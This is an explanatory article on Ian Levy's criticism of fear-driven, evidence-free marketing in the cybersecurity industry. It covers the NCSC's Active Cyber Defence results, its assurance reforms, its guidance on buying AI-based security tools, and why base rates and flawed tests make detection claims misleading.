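# Ian Levy's criticism of AI hype and "magic" claims in cybersecurity products

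## Who is Ian Levy, and what did he accuse security companies of?

Ian Levy is a British computer scientist who served as the first technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the public, companies and government on security. In speeches in 2016 and 2017, he accused security companies of frightening their customers and then selling them "magic amulets", his name for products sold as protection against every attack with no evidence that they work. He was criticizing the security industry as a whole. In 2019, the NCSC published separate guidance on tools marketed as AI.

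Levy came to the job from inside GCHQ. *GCHQ's real agent "Q"*, a New Statesman profile (Dunn, 2019), traces his path from the Sinclair ZX-81 computer his parents bought him in 1981, through a mathematics degree at Warwick and a doctorate, to the agency's entrance exam. Each problem in the three-hour exam had a trick that cut the time needed to solve it from an hour to five minutes. Levy told Dunn that security work depends on the same habit of looking for the hole in a set of rules, and that GCHQ really wants to know whether a recruit can be "a devious little sod".

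Levy was already GCHQ's technical director for cyber security and resilience when he took the NCSC post on 3 October 2016, according to *Ian Levy*, a biography from the privacy association IAPP. He announced his departure in October 2022, after more than 22 years in government, with a farewell essay that The Stack put at 6,000 words. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, praised him at length and also called him "an occasional royal pain in the arse", in a tribute included in The Record's *What’s next for NCSC’s Ian Levy?*. Levy then went to Amazon. *Dr Ian Levy*, a profile from the defence think tank RUSI, which made him a fellow, lists him as a vice-president and distinguished engineer in Amazon Security.

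### What security companies sell

Security companies sell software, equipment and services meant to keep intruders out of computers or raise the alarm when one gets in. Much of this work is detection, which means picking out the events on a network that belong to an attack. The older method uses written rules. An analyst takes a malicious program apart, finds a sequence of code that harmless programs lack, and adds it to a list. The product then blocks any file containing that sequence. A rule can also describe behaviour, such as fifty failed log-ins to one account within a minute. An engineer can read such a rule and see why it set off an alarm, but it will miss an attack that nobody has described yet.

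With machine learning, software derives its rules from data rather than from a programmer. Developers feed in a large collection of files labelled harmful or harmless, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its scores separate the two groups. It then scores files outside that collection and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Other products work without labelled attacks. They build a statistical picture of normal activity on a network and flag departures from it. Both kinds can catch an attack for which no rule exists. But the buyer often cannot tell why a file scored high, and lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also produces more false alarms, in which the tool reports harmless events as attacks.

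Customers have trouble telling a good security product from a bad one, whichever method it uses. Mike Petsalis, a reader commenting on security writer Graham Cluley's blog post *Security firms need to stop exaggerating hacker’s abilities*, observed that nobody really sees a security product working until it fails and something goes wrong. A quiet year may mean that the product worked or that no one attacked, so ineffective products can still sell well.

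### The accusation

Levy made the accusation at the WIRED Security conference in London in October 2016, the month he took up his post. According to SecurityWeek's *Fighting Cyber Security FUD and Hype* ("FUD" stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt), he said people will naturally be afraid if they hear that attacks come from "winged ninja cyber monkeys" in a foreign country who can break into a machine just by thinking about it. He added that security companies have every incentive to make attacks sound that frightening because they want to sell their magic amulets.

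He came back to it in November at Future Decoded, a Microsoft conference in London, and again on 1 February 2017 at Enigma, a security conference that the computing association USENIX held in Oakland, California. The Enigma speech made the news. The half-hour talk was mainly about the NCSC's own technical projects. Levy (2017) promised an account of them, with data, in the abstract on the conference's website, *National Scale Cyber Security*, and did not mention security companies there. In HuffPost UK's *Security Witchcraft And Voodoo*, an industry blogger who spoke to him that week agreed with the sentiment but thought that the press had in many ways taken his comments out of context.

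At Enigma, Levy complained that "massively incentivised companies" get to decide how the public sees the cybersecurity threat, according to BBC News' *Security firms 'overstate hackers' abilities to boost sales'*. SecurityWeek gave its own explanation of how this happens. A company publishes a press release or blog post about a threat it has discovered, journalists short of time repeat the company's term for it (such as "cyber Pearl Harbor"), and the term passes into ordinary speech after a few big publications have used it.

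Levy also accused security companies of making attackers seem unbeatable. His main example was the phrase "advanced persistent threat", or APT, the industry's term for a skilled, patient attacker, often backed by a state. He accepted the category but objected to companies using the label for nearly every attacker. The industry makes everything sound "really, really bad; because then you can't possibly defend yourself", he said at Future Decoded, according to ITPro's *Top GCHQ director calls security industry "witchcraft"*.

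That leaves the buyer with no choice but to trust the seller. Information Age's *Are cyber security firms playing up hackers' abilities?* quoted Levy's version of the sales pitch more fully than the BBC did. In it, the company in effect tells its customers "you lot are too stupid to understand this" and that it alone can help. Levy twice called this "medieval witchcraft". The message helps the seller, because someone who believes the danger is beyond understanding will not ask what a product stops or how often it fails. *Chimeras, Snake Oil and … Buy My Magic Amulet and You'll be Fine* (2019), a blog post praising the Enigma talk, gives a small example. A consultant had told a company to move to a longer encryption key, claiming that hackers had broken the 128-bit version of AES, a standard cipher. They had not, but a client who relies on the consultant's word has no way to know that.

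At Future Decoded, Levy extended the complaint to advice that blames ordinary users for badly designed systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *#FutureDecoded NCSC Stresses Need for Transparency over Fear* quotes him calling the advice to open attachments only from trusted senders "the most stupid advice I have ever heard", because his granny has no way to judge an email. Advice to change passwords regularly came second. His team estimated that following the rules for an average number of accounts amounted to memorising a new 660-digit number every month.

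He also thought the fear did harm beyond wasting security budgets. Silicon UK's *National Cyber Security Centre Head* reported his warning that people would be too scared to use connected cars or put information into cloud services. He also mentioned AI, but as a technology whose benefits the country would miss, not as something security companies were overselling. In the same talk, he complained that he had never seen evidence for the often-repeated claim that cybercrime costs the UK £27 billion a year, and said he wanted to replace fear with published data.

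### Toerags and an old flaw

Levy expanded APT as "adequate pernicious toerags" ("toerag" is British slang for a contemptible person). He chose "adequate" because, according to ITPro, many attackers rely on old weaknesses that victims haven't patched even though a patch exists, so they only need to be good enough.

Levy's example was a British telecoms company that had been taken offline by a technique older than the person suspected of using it. Press reports of the speech mostly left the company unnamed, but Cluley and SecurityWeek identified it as TalkTalk, and IBTimes UK's *Are cybersecurity firms exaggerating the threat of hackers to help sell 'silver bullet' products?* dated the attack to 2015. The technique was SQL injection, which exploits the way many websites build database commands from the text visitors type into a form. If the programmers haven't kept the command and the typed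 text separate, a visitor can type in part of a command and the database will run it, perhaps returning every customer's records. Cluley wrote that any decent web programmer learns about this on the first day of a secure coding course. TalkTalk had at first described a "significant and sustained" assault, which suggests that security companies aren't the only ones who benefit from the image of the brilliant hacker, because a company that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attacker seems highly skilled.

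In an interview that the journalist Josh Loeb published later that February, Levy said that a spotty fifteen-year-old, a criminal gang and a nation state all work within the same limits of computer science, and differ in how much they are willing to invest. He wanted the security industry to think more like aircraft engineers. After three de Havilland Comets broke up in the air in the 1950s, manufacturers stopped making planes with square windows, and strengthened and monitored the ones already flying. He called this harm reduction, which means accepting that flaws exist and limiting the harm they can do. In his view, the security industry instead chases flaws one at a time.

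### The industry's replies

Some companies agreed with Levy. David Gibson of Varonis told Information Age that Levy was "absolutely right", and that most businesses were unready even for unskilled attackers. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of High-Tech Bridge, blamed investors. In Bannister (2017), *VC-financed cybersecurity firms are conjuring exaggerated stories of “omnipotent hackers”*, he said that venture capital funds push young companies to raise sales by any means, so they spend the money on stories about hackers instead of on technology. Both men were talking about competitors, and agreeing with Levy was decent marketing, but they were also describing their own industry.

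Mike Ahmadi of Synopsys was the angriest of the critics. In IoT Now's *Companies react as UK cyber security boss accuses them of peddling 'witchcraft'*, he called it nonsense to say that anyone had overstated hackers' abilities. He cited the researchers who stopped a moving car by remote control in 2015 and the intruders who took millions of records from the US government's personnel office. He added that an attacker's use of an old, known flaw doesn't show how capable that attacker is. He was right about this, because an attacker who can get in through an old flaw has no reason to try anything harder. The TalkTalk case therefore can't show how skilled the intruder might have been, but it does show a company what to fix first, which is enough to support Levy's argument against security products sold as magic amulets.

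Three other objections defended the size of the threat but, perhaps unintentionally, also cast doubt on how well the industry's products work. Brian Laing of Lastline cited continuing breaches as proof that attackers have the advantage, and said that most of the industries concerned already had several layers of security. Paul Calatayud of FireMon said that Levy was focusing on the wrong issue, since breaches happen whether or not the attackers are skilled, and that traditional antivirus, by its makers' own account, blocks 40% of malicious software. (Tech Monitor attributed part of Calatayud's statement to Gibson, which would have put Gibson on both sides of the argument.) Philip Lieberman of Lieberman Software told IBTimes UK that the threat was real and that only the products' effectiveness was in question, but their effectiveness was half of what Levy was questioning.

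Levy never denied that highly skilled attackers exist. The Science Museum's *Fighting for diversity on the cyber crime front line* describes a festival talk in June 2019 in which he discussed a campaign by Russian military intelligence alongside the toerags. He told Dunn that intruders, probably Chinese, had put back doors into the code of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, and that nobody noticed for a year. A joke about toerags is poor guidance for a company in Juniper's position. But state-backed attackers do not always use advanced techniques. Levy also told Dunn that Russian military intelligence got into British telecoms equipment by trying simple things, helped by controls that the operator had left reachable from the internet. When a reader raised attacks on defence firms, Cluley concluded that these are serious but that most businesses are unlikely to face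 them.

Levy's account also leaves out the useful work security companies do. They investigate intrusions, and much of what the public knows about state hacking comes from them. In 2013, for example, the American company Mandiant published detailed evidence tying one prolific group to a unit of the Chinese army. Their products can also be useful against toerags. Max Pritchard, who had worked in network security for twenty years, pointed out under Cluley's post that a properly configured web application firewall, an ordinary commercial product, can block common attacks such as SQL injection.

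The question of who benefits from a description of the threat also applies to Levy and GCHQ. The agency spies on computers as well as defending them, and it sometimes keeps a flaw secret because the flaw is useful. Levy told Dunn that GCHQ tells the manufacturer by default unless there is an overriding intelligence case against it, but that flaws an ally has shared with the agency normally stay secret. He had suggested ways for the authorities to gain access to encrypted conversations with a court's permission, and one member of the Enigma audience heckled him over plans to filter internet content. When Dunn asked whether he understood why people might trust a social media company more than their own government, he laughed and said he had no question about why they didn't trust him. The government was also promoting its own cybersecurity programme. At Future Decoded the chancellor, Philip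 Hammond, announced a £1.9 billion plan that included the means to retaliate against attackers, and at Enigma Levy recommended the NCSC's work to businesses as "not completely crap". These interests don't make him wrong about the security companies, and it is hard to see what a spy agency gains from telling people that most hackers are mediocre.

Pritchard's other objection was stronger. He wrote that in twenty years, almost every buyer he had met could ignore a supplier's exaggerations but struggled to persuade a board to spend money before an attack had done damage. Gavin Millard of Tenable agreed with Levy that any security trade show is full of embellishment, but he also thought that professionals saw through it. Levy had plenty of examples of frightening sales talk, but the reports of his three talks contain no measurement of how often it works on buyers or how much money they waste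 as a result. "Where's the evidence?" Pritchard asked, and he accused Levy of spreading fear about salespeople.

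## What evidence did Levy want instead?

Levy (2016) argued that cyber security lacked "unbiased data and evidence" in *Active Cyber Defence*, a post on the NCSC's blog three months before the Enigma talk. He wanted to bring some science to the subject, and said this would need peer review most of all. The post introduced Active Cyber Defence, the NCSC's programme of automated national services against common attacks such as fake government email. Levy promised to publish what its measures achieved and to try them on government before asking companies to adopt them.

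Levy also acknowledged uncertainty about a planned experiment, which would put software on government workstations and send records of their activity to a central system to see whether this could reveal previously unknown attacks. "We don't know yet," he wrote, although security companies were already selling products on the promise that they could do it.

Levy set out his standard most fully six years later in his farewell essay, *So long and thanks for all the bits*. He complained that vendors make large claims without the evidence to support them, and he distinguished measuring activity from measuring reduced harm. For example, a filter that blocks ten million emails may not make its customers safer if criminals respond by sending twice as many, or if nobody would have opened the blocked ones anyway. Measuring harm requires comparing the number of hijacked accounts or the amount of money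 stolen with and without the product.

Levy blamed much of the problem on incentives and criticised his own side too. The Stack quotes his complaint that national security officials too often expect companies to "manage our national security risk by proxy, often without even telling them". A telecoms company buys equipment to serve customers at a profit. It has little reason to pay extra to frustrate a foreign intelligence service unless the government explains the danger and then pays or compels it to act. Similarly, a company selling security products has little reason to pay for good tests, which may produce embarrassing results, when customers buy without them.

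### A market where buyers can't judge quality

George Akerlof gave the standard economic account of such markets in 1970, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad but buyers don't, so buyers will only pay the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then stop selling, which lowers the average quality and makes the price fall again. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied the argument to security software in 2001. A company that spends heavily on making its product work can't charge more for it if customers can't see the difference, and an accurate figure such as "stops 92%" looks weak beside a rival's "stops everything".

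There is some testimony that this has happened, but little measurement. ArnoldIT's blog post *Cyber Security* (2022) describes a panel at the RSA security conference where Hubback, of the advisory company ISTARI, reported that 90% of the people interviewed thought their security technology didn't deliver what vendors claimed. This is a count of disappointed buyers, and ISTARI sells advice to such buyers. In Fortune (2020), the head of an email security company described that market as "littered with false claims" and declared a financial stake in saying so.

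The theory also helps answer Pritchard's objection that experienced buyers ignore exaggeration. They may well ignore it, but a buyer who disbelieves every brochure equally still can't identify the better product, and the company that made it gets no reward.

### Why a certificate doesn't settle the matter

One way to get evidence about a security product is to have an independent laboratory check it. Checks that are supposed to justify confidence in a product are known in the security world as assurance. Levy thought the existing assurance schemes worked badly, and his farewell essay used two of them as examples.

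Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a document listing the product's security functions and the conditions under which they should work, and a licensed laboratory checks the product against it. Even a genuine certificate can be of little use to a buyer, because it applies to one version in one configuration, possibly one that nobody uses, and doesn't cover anything the vendor's document omits. NESAS, a scheme from the mobile industry association GSMA, covers phone network equipment. Auditors review how the manufacturer develops its products, and laboratories put the equipment through a fixed set of tests. A pass shows that the equipment met those tests, but a determined attacker will try methods the tests don't cover.

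Levy also complained that laboratories compete to be lenient. The vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory with a reputation for failing products will lose work to a more lenient one. Anderson had made the same criticism of Common Criteria in 2001.

Levy preferred principles-based assurance, which the NCSC set out in a 2021 white paper. The method borrows from safety engineering. Quantum Communications Hub's *Principles Based Assurance QComms Sector* (2024) describes the first element, the claim, as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument connects the claim to evidence. A manufacturer might claim that a router will run only software the manufacturer has signed. The argument would be that a chip checks the signature before anything else starts, and the evidence would include the results of trying to start the router with altered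 software. A buyer can disagree with any of these steps, which isn't possible with a certificate.

The NCSC has continued this work since Levy left. In *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, Duncan A says it changed its plan in February 2025 from a single service to several based on the method. The NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* page describes one of them, Cyber Resilience Testing, as a way to gain confidence in how well a product resists attack. BSI, a British testing and certification company, explains that this testing produces no certificate and sets no minimum level. The NCSC left these out deliberately so that the people responsible for a risk wouldn't rely on a certificate that didn't fit their situation. For example, a transport company may care most about staying in service, and a school about keeping pupils' records private. BSI adds that no purchasing rule yet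 requires the testing.

But many buyers wanted certificates because they couldn't evaluate a technical argument. For *Characterising assurance*, Spencer (2022) interviewed practitioners while the old schemes were closing, and found that they knew things had to change but were unsure what would follow. Spencer's later policy report, *Assurance by Principle* (2023), called the new model bold and recommended that the NCSC keep a team specialising in how to communicate assurance. That recommendation seems right, because if only specialists can follow the argument, everyone else will go back to trusting whoever presents it.

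### Listing the attacks that a product blocks

Levy also proposed that vendors list which attack paths each feature of a product blocks, and in what configuration. An attack path is the series of steps an outside intruder takes to get what they want. A common one begins with an email linking to a fake log-in page. The victim types in a password, and the criminal uses it to log in to the victim's mailbox and send the victim's customers an invoice with a new bank account number.

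A product that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, blocks this path at the log-in, but only if the company has switched off older ways of collecting email that need just a password. A vendor following Levy's proposal would have to state this condition. The buyer could then compare the lists for several products and see, for example, that three of them block the same step while none blocks another. Such a list can't include a path that nobody has thought of, but it can cover a new virus if the virus has to take one of the listed steps to do its damage.

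Suppose a company advertises an email filter as "our AI stops all unknown threats". A single missed malicious email would disprove this claim, unless the company explained away every miss, which would make the claim meaningless. To meet Levy's standard, the company would first have to name a specific attack and define "unknown" in a way that someone else could check. For example, it could choose emails from outside the customer's organisation that link to a fake Microsoft log-in page, at a web address that was on no public blocklist when the email arrived.

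The company tests version 4.2 configured to scan links and quarantine suspicious messages, with no exemptions for trusted suppliers. Exemptions matter a lot because customers often make them, and criminals often send email from a supplier's hijacked account.

The company freezes the software at the end of February and tests it on the email that twelve customers receive in March. None of the twelve supplied training data. Analysts who can't see the filter's results label the messages a month later, when more is known about the links. They find 2,000 emails of the chosen kind and 500,000 harmless ones. The filter quarantined 1,840 of the 2,000 (92%) and 250 of the harmless ones.

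Those 2,000 emails belong to only 40 campaigns, and a filter that catches one email in a campaign will usually catch the others. The filter caught 37 of the 40 campaigns. Treating every email as a separate test gives a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 93% for the catch rate. Counting campaigns is fairer and widens the interval to about 80% to 97%. O'Reilly's *Evaluating cybersecurity product claims with a critical eye* recommends that buyers ask vendors about sampling error and whether the sample was representative.

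The company can now claim that version 4.2, with link scanning on and no exemptions, quarantined 92% of emails linking to fake Microsoft log-in pages on unlisted addresses. It can add that the test covered twelve organisations whose email the filter had never processed, and that the filter wrongly quarantined one harmless email in 2,000. That is too detailed for an advertisement, but a customer whose filter catches only 60% can ask why. The figure still measures the filter's activity, so to show reduced harm the company would have to switch the filter on for a random half of a customer's mailboxes and count the hijacked accounts in each half. Both tests apply whether or not the filter uses AI.

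### Did Levy meet his own standard?

Active Cyber Defence gave Levy the chance to show what published evidence would look like. Its best-known part deals with forged email. Email was designed without a check on the sender's address, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from the tax office. An internet standard called DMARC adds one. The owner of an address such as gov.uk publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email and a key for checking their digital signatures. The owner also publishes an instruction to deliver messages that fail both checks, treat them as spam or refuse them. The company that runs the recipient's mailbox normally follows this instruction and reports the failures to the owner.

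Russell, who was on loan from the UK government, and Kostyuk reviewed the first year's results favourably in *Evaluating the U.K.'s 'Active Cyber Defence' Program* (2018). By the end of 2017, the government had applied DMARC to only 10% of the domains it regularly used, yet the programme had blocked an average of 4.5 million forged messages a month, and 30.3 million in June alone. The NCSC also paid the company Netcraft to find fraudulent websites and ask their hosts to remove them. The median time that malicious sites in the UK stayed up fell from 26 hours to three. By Levy's own distinction, the number of blocked emails measures activity, while the time a fake site stays up is closer to a measure of harm, since the site can't collect passwords after its host has removed it.

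The most quoted result concerns phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money by posing as someone they trust. Computer Weekly reported from the programme's second annual report that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, was the 16th most phished brand in the world in 2016 and 146th by the end of 2018. This is an impressive fall, but a brand's rank also depends on how often other brands are phished. HMRC remained the most phished UK government brand in 2018, according to Professional Security.

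The case that the programme caused the fall rests partly on what happened to other agencies. According to the NCSC's third annual report, *Active Cyber Defence*, scams in the name of TV Licensing and the vehicle licensing agency DVLA rose as HMRC's rank fell. DVLA then changed its email domains and protected the sender names on its text messages, and scams using its name dropped sharply in mid-2019. Two agencies improving after they adopted similar protections is better evidence than one, although the rise elsewhere suggests that some criminals switched to impersonating other agencies. Levy was relaxed about criminals moving to new targets. *UK Active Cyber Defence* (Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) quotes him as saying, "My job is not to beat cybercrime. It's to send it to France". The UK's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.3% in 2016 to 2% in 2018, but that figure doesn't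 show whether phishing decreased worldwide or moved to other countries.

DMARC also doesn't protect against addresses that merely look official, because their owners can set up DMARC for them too. Levy's 2016 post included one such address, "honestly-we-wouldnt-lie.xyz", in an example. In 2019, the NCSC found about 8,700 deceptive addresses, of which 99 went on to host government-themed phishing, up from 21 the year before.

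Later figures complicate the HMRC story. Say (2021) reported in *Report shows surge in government themed phishing* that government-themed phishing more than doubled in 2020, with HMRC again the most common disguise. The NCSC took down 1,277 HMRC phishing campaigns in 2019. Its *Active Cyber Defence The 5th Year* gives a figure of 2,592 for 2021. Criminals may have run more scams, or the NCSC may have found more of them, especially after it began asking the public to forward suspicious emails in 2020. The NCSC acknowledged in its third annual report that such counts are hard to interpret, since more blocks might mean that the defences were stopping more attacks, and fewer might mean that attackers had gone elsewhere. Because either change could be read as success, the number of blocks is weak evidence unless someone has said beforehand which way it should move.

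Levy had also admitted to selection bias. Stevens and colleagues cite his first-year report as evidence that the NCSC knew unintended bias gets into the training of its machine learning. Software trained on known attacks will be better at finding similar ones. The takedown counts have a similar weakness because they omit scams that nobody noticed.

The programme was open about its results. The NCSC published its figures every year and invited readers to challenge them. In the third report, it repeated an earlier guess about why attackers were using fewer internet addresses, and said it had no evidence for it. Product brochures rarely make such admissions. Stevens and colleagues, who met Levy during an evaluation funded by a research council, praised the NCSC for publishing failures as well as successes, and called the early attempts at measurement encouraging but preliminary. They and Russell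 and Kostyuk reviewed the programme from outside, but used the NCSC's own figures rather than independent measurements.

Levy's programme, Active Cyber Defence, was also one of the few areas where the National Audit Office thought the government had enough evidence to understand the effect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NAO Criticizes UK's Failing National Cyber Program*. The audit office's *Progress of the 2016–2021 National Cyber Security Programme* (2019) found that officials were not measuring 107 of the 326 metrics they had chosen for the national programme and strategy, in some cases because they had little confidence in the evidence.

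A security company could fairly reply that Levy had advantages it lacks. Nobody can count the attacks a product deterred, and customers seldom let a vendor publish what happened on their networks. Levy had a partial answer to the first problem. DMARC reports count the forged emails that mailbox companies refused, though not the people those emails would have fooled, and the time a fake site stays online can be measured whether or not anyone falls for it. He avoided the second problem by starting with government, whose results the NCSC could publish. Computer Weekly's *NCSC's Levy steps down after 20-year intelligence career* reports that his farewell essay also looked to closer collaboration between peers that would preserve victims' privacy. This might help defenders learn from one another's incidents, but it wouldn't give a buyer a figure for a particular product. A vendor could still publish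 combined results without naming any customer, as the invented filter company did.

Neither answer works for rare, highly skilled attacks. A company may face one in a decade, too few for a before-and-after comparison. Levy said from the start that Active Cyber Defence would not at first affect "the really targeted attacks". The best available evidence for these is probably a staged attack, in which hired testers try a path that the vendor says its product blocks. They can find out whether the product blocks it, but not how often real attackers will try it.

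## What did Levy and the NCSC say about security tools sold as AI?

Levy's demand for evidence covered every security product, with or without AI. The press reports of his three talks don't quote him on AI products. The closest is Silicon UK's paraphrase of his warning at Future Decoded that fearmongering would keep the UK from benefiting from AI. He was criticizing frightening talk about hackers, not AI. He reasoned that a company can't judge the risk of adopting something new without data on what goes wrong and how often.

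Levy used alcohol as a comparison. The chief medical officer had just lowered the recommended weekly limit and said that no amount was safe. Levy said that the risk of death at the new limit, which people had put at 1%, was lower than the risk from eating two bacon sandwiches a week or "watching Downton Abbey". People can weigh a 1% risk against the pleasure of a drink, which is hard to do when they're told only that no amount is safe. He wanted computer users to have information they could weigh in the same way. "Give them information, let them make decisions," he said in that talk, according to ITPro.

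In his first-year report on Active Cyber Defence, Levy admitted to bias in the NCSC's own machine learning, not a vendor's. He would probably have called an AI product with no evidence behind it a magic amulet, but that is an inference from his general position.

The frightening sales pitch Levy described also came in an AI version. In Computer Weekly's *Intelligent ways to tackle cyber attack*, Max Heinemeyer of Darktrace, a British company that sells AI security tools, urged businesses to adopt AI defences "before offensive AI becomes mainstream". Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, had given a calmer account at a London arms fair in 2019. Batey's *DSEI 2019* reported him saying that none of the 600 or so incidents the NCSC handled each year involved attackers using AI to break in. "The brutal truth is, they don't need to," he said, making the same point as Levy's remark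 about toerags. Chichester added that attackers were using AI to sort through stolen data and choose their targets. His figure describes 2019 and doesn't show what attackers do now.

### The NCSC's advice to buyers

The NCSC published guidance in 2019 on "intelligent security tools", meaning security products that use AI, usually machine learning, to detect or respond to attacks. A blog post with the same main title, *Intelligent security tools: are they a smart choice for you?* (2019), appeared under the NCSC's name on 29 or 31 July, depending on the record. Levy was technical director at the time and may well have approved both texts, but his job is his only known connection to them.

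*Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study that GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, lists the guidance among 19 publications on the responsible use of AI. It describes the guidance as help for organisations that are buying or developing AI security tools. The law firm CMS gives a much fuller account, mixed with its own legal advice. CMS divides the guidance into four parts: whether the buyer needs AI, what data the tool uses, what skills and resources it takes to run, and how to get the most from it.

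Before choosing a product, a company should work out which problem it wants to solve and whether changing its existing methods would solve it. For example, if employees keep typing their passwords into fake log-in pages, requiring a second proof of identity may help more than software that looks for odd log-ins afterwards. The company should then ask what would happen if the tool made a mistake, and whether the tool will advise a person or act by itself. Software that automatically disconnects suspicious computers might stop an intruder within seconds, but it might also cut a hospital ward off from its records because a nurse used a new machine. CMS adds that the person responsible for stepping in needs the authority to do so, and that some tools leave no opportunity to step in.

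Product labels give buyers little help with any of this. The slides for a webinar on CyBOK's *AI for Security* collect phrases such as "Powered by AI" and "AI-backed security", which could describe almost anything. Petra Wenham, a security expert at the computing institute BCS, told Computer Weekly that people wanted to know whether AI was "just analytics rebranded for sales purposes". CMS points out that antivirus products are fairly easy to compare because the market is mature, while a new kind of AI product may have no close rival. It recommends allowing plenty of time to talk to vendors, but vendors make the claims that buyers are trying to check.

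Questions about data matter more for machine learning tools than for ordinary software. The buyer should find out what data the tool requires, whether the company can supply it in the right format, and why the vendor wants anything sensitive. Missing or mislabelled data will make the tool worse. Many vendors also pool data from several customers, according to CMS. Pooling gives the software more attacks to learn from, but the other customers may be very different from the buyer. A tool trained on banks' network traffic could mistake the first morning of a school term, when a thousand pupils log in at once, for an attack. CMS also advises buyers to ask whether the tool keeps learning after delivery. If it doesn't, it may become less accurate as the company changes. If it does, mistaken feedback from its operators can introduce a bias.

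AI security tools also take work to run. CMS warns that many aren't "plug and play", so the buyer may have to hire or train people and pay for more software to collect and store the tool's data. A company that depends on the vendor for support is also in trouble if the vendor raises its prices or drops the product. Rhode (2023) makes a similar point in *AI for Security*, a guide for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), a reference work whose copyright belongs to the NCSC. Somebody still has to label examples, investigate alarms, test the tool at intervals and take over when it fails, although vendors sometimes advertise AI as a way to save on staff.

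To get the most from a tool, a company should use it only for the job the tool was bought to do, keep checking its performance and have a fallback. CMS says that the NCSC emphasised the difference between detecting an anomaly and understanding whether a threat is real. For example, downloading 4,000 files at 2 a.m. is an anomaly, but the employee responsible may be stealing the files or may have a 9 a.m. deadline, and usually a person has to find out which.

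These questions are sensible, but the buyer has to do almost all the work of answering them, whereas Levy wanted vendors to publish the evidence. CMS's checklist also doesn't ask how many attacks a tool misses or how many false alarms it raises. A buyer who doesn't ask either may find that a tool with excellent test results performs badly in use.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a large company's network produces 10 million events a day, such as log-ins, file transfers and connections to websites, and 100 of them are attacks. The company buys a tool that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it catches 99 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless events, which is about 10,000 false alarms. So only about one alarm in 100 is real:

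99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.98%

If an analyst needs five minutes to investigate each alarm, the day's alarms take about 840 hours, or the full working day of 105 analysts. The company would have far fewer analysts, and they would start to skim the alarms.

The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks, which here is one in 100,000. In a sales demonstration with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, the same tool would raise 990 true alarms and one false one, which would impress a buyer. Of the 2,090 messages quarantined by the email filter in the earlier example, 1,840 (88%) were phishing, mainly because the base rate was much higher, at about one email in 250.

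Accuracy, the share of all events that a tool classifies correctly, does not reveal the problem. The tool on the company's network is 99.9% accurate, but a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, because it would misclassify only 100 of 10 million events.

Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add one true alarm a day, while halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the tool could flag only about one harmless event in 100,000. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist whose work Rhode cites, made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999 and reached a similar requirement. Security specialists have therefore known about the problem for a long time, so it is harder to excuse a vendor who advertises only a catch rate.

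### What the tools are good for

The same figures also show why companies buy these tools. At one second per event, a person would need 116 days without sleep to read one day's 10 million events. The tool reduces these to about 10,100 alarms and misses one attack. A randomly chosen alarm is about a thousand times more likely to be an attack than a randomly chosen event.

Ranking the alarms also helps. If the analysts have time for 200 alarms a day, and the 200 that the tool scores highest include 60 of the 99 real ones, then 30% of the alarms they read are real. For tools whose alarms people have to interpret, Rhode recommends counting how many of the top-ranked alarms are relevant. The analysts in this example would still miss 40 attacks, so a buyer needs that number too. But an intruder often causes several events on the way in, and the analysts may need to notice only one.

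Rhode adds that machine learning can adjust to new data without an engineer rewriting the rules. Babuta and colleagues say modern attacks require responses much faster than human decisions allow. GCHQ commissioned their independent study, but to support using AI against new threats, they rely on a report by Darktrace, which sells AI for this purpose. Darktrace says AI can "uniquely spot" the signs of a threat that nobody has seen before.

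In March 2020, according to Computer Weekly, Darktrace's software contained an attack by the Chinese group APT41, which was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Zoho ManageEngine, a product for managing company computers. Heinemeyer said the software had recognised the attack without prior knowledge of it. But vendors publicise their successes, and a buyer can't tell from one success how many other attacks the software missed or how many false alarms it raised that month.

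The Ministry of Defence had less to gain from exaggerating. Defence Digital's *Machine learning for cyber defence* (2020) describes a project that began in early 2019 with the hypothesis that machine learning could make the ministry's security work quicker and more effective. After a first trial, the team tested its methods on data representative of the ministry's own, then put an initial version into live service. Testing a hypothesis before deployment is good practice, and close to what Levy promised for Active Cyber Defence. But the ministry was still evaluating its own work, and its decision to adopt it doesn't show how many attacks the tool stops.

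Letting software act on its own alarms is riskier than letting it sort them. When Rhode was writing in 2023, automated response products generally used machine learning to detect attacks but followed written rules when responding, because an unforeseen response could interrupt the business.

### How tests flatter a tool

The calculation assumed that the tool's error rates were known. Real buyers have to rely on someone's measurements, and even researchers with nothing to sell have often measured error rates badly. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences over the previous decade and found serious mistakes in all of them. Rhode's guide highlights the three mistakes that researchers most often made without acknowledging them.

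One is sampling bias, where the harmless and malicious examples differ in some way unrelated to the attack. If researchers take harmless phone apps from Google's store and most of the malicious ones from Chinese stores, the software may learn to tell the stores apart. It will score very well in testing and then let through a malicious app from Google's store.

Another is data snooping, in which a tool is trained on information it couldn't have had in real use. Suppose a researcher collects malicious programs from 2018 to 2021, shuffles them and trains the software on a random half. The software is then tested on an attack from 2019 after being trained on later versions of it from 2021. Rhode describes this as giving the model clairvoyant insight into future attacks. Training on the earlier years and testing on the later ones would avoid this, and would probably produce a lower score.

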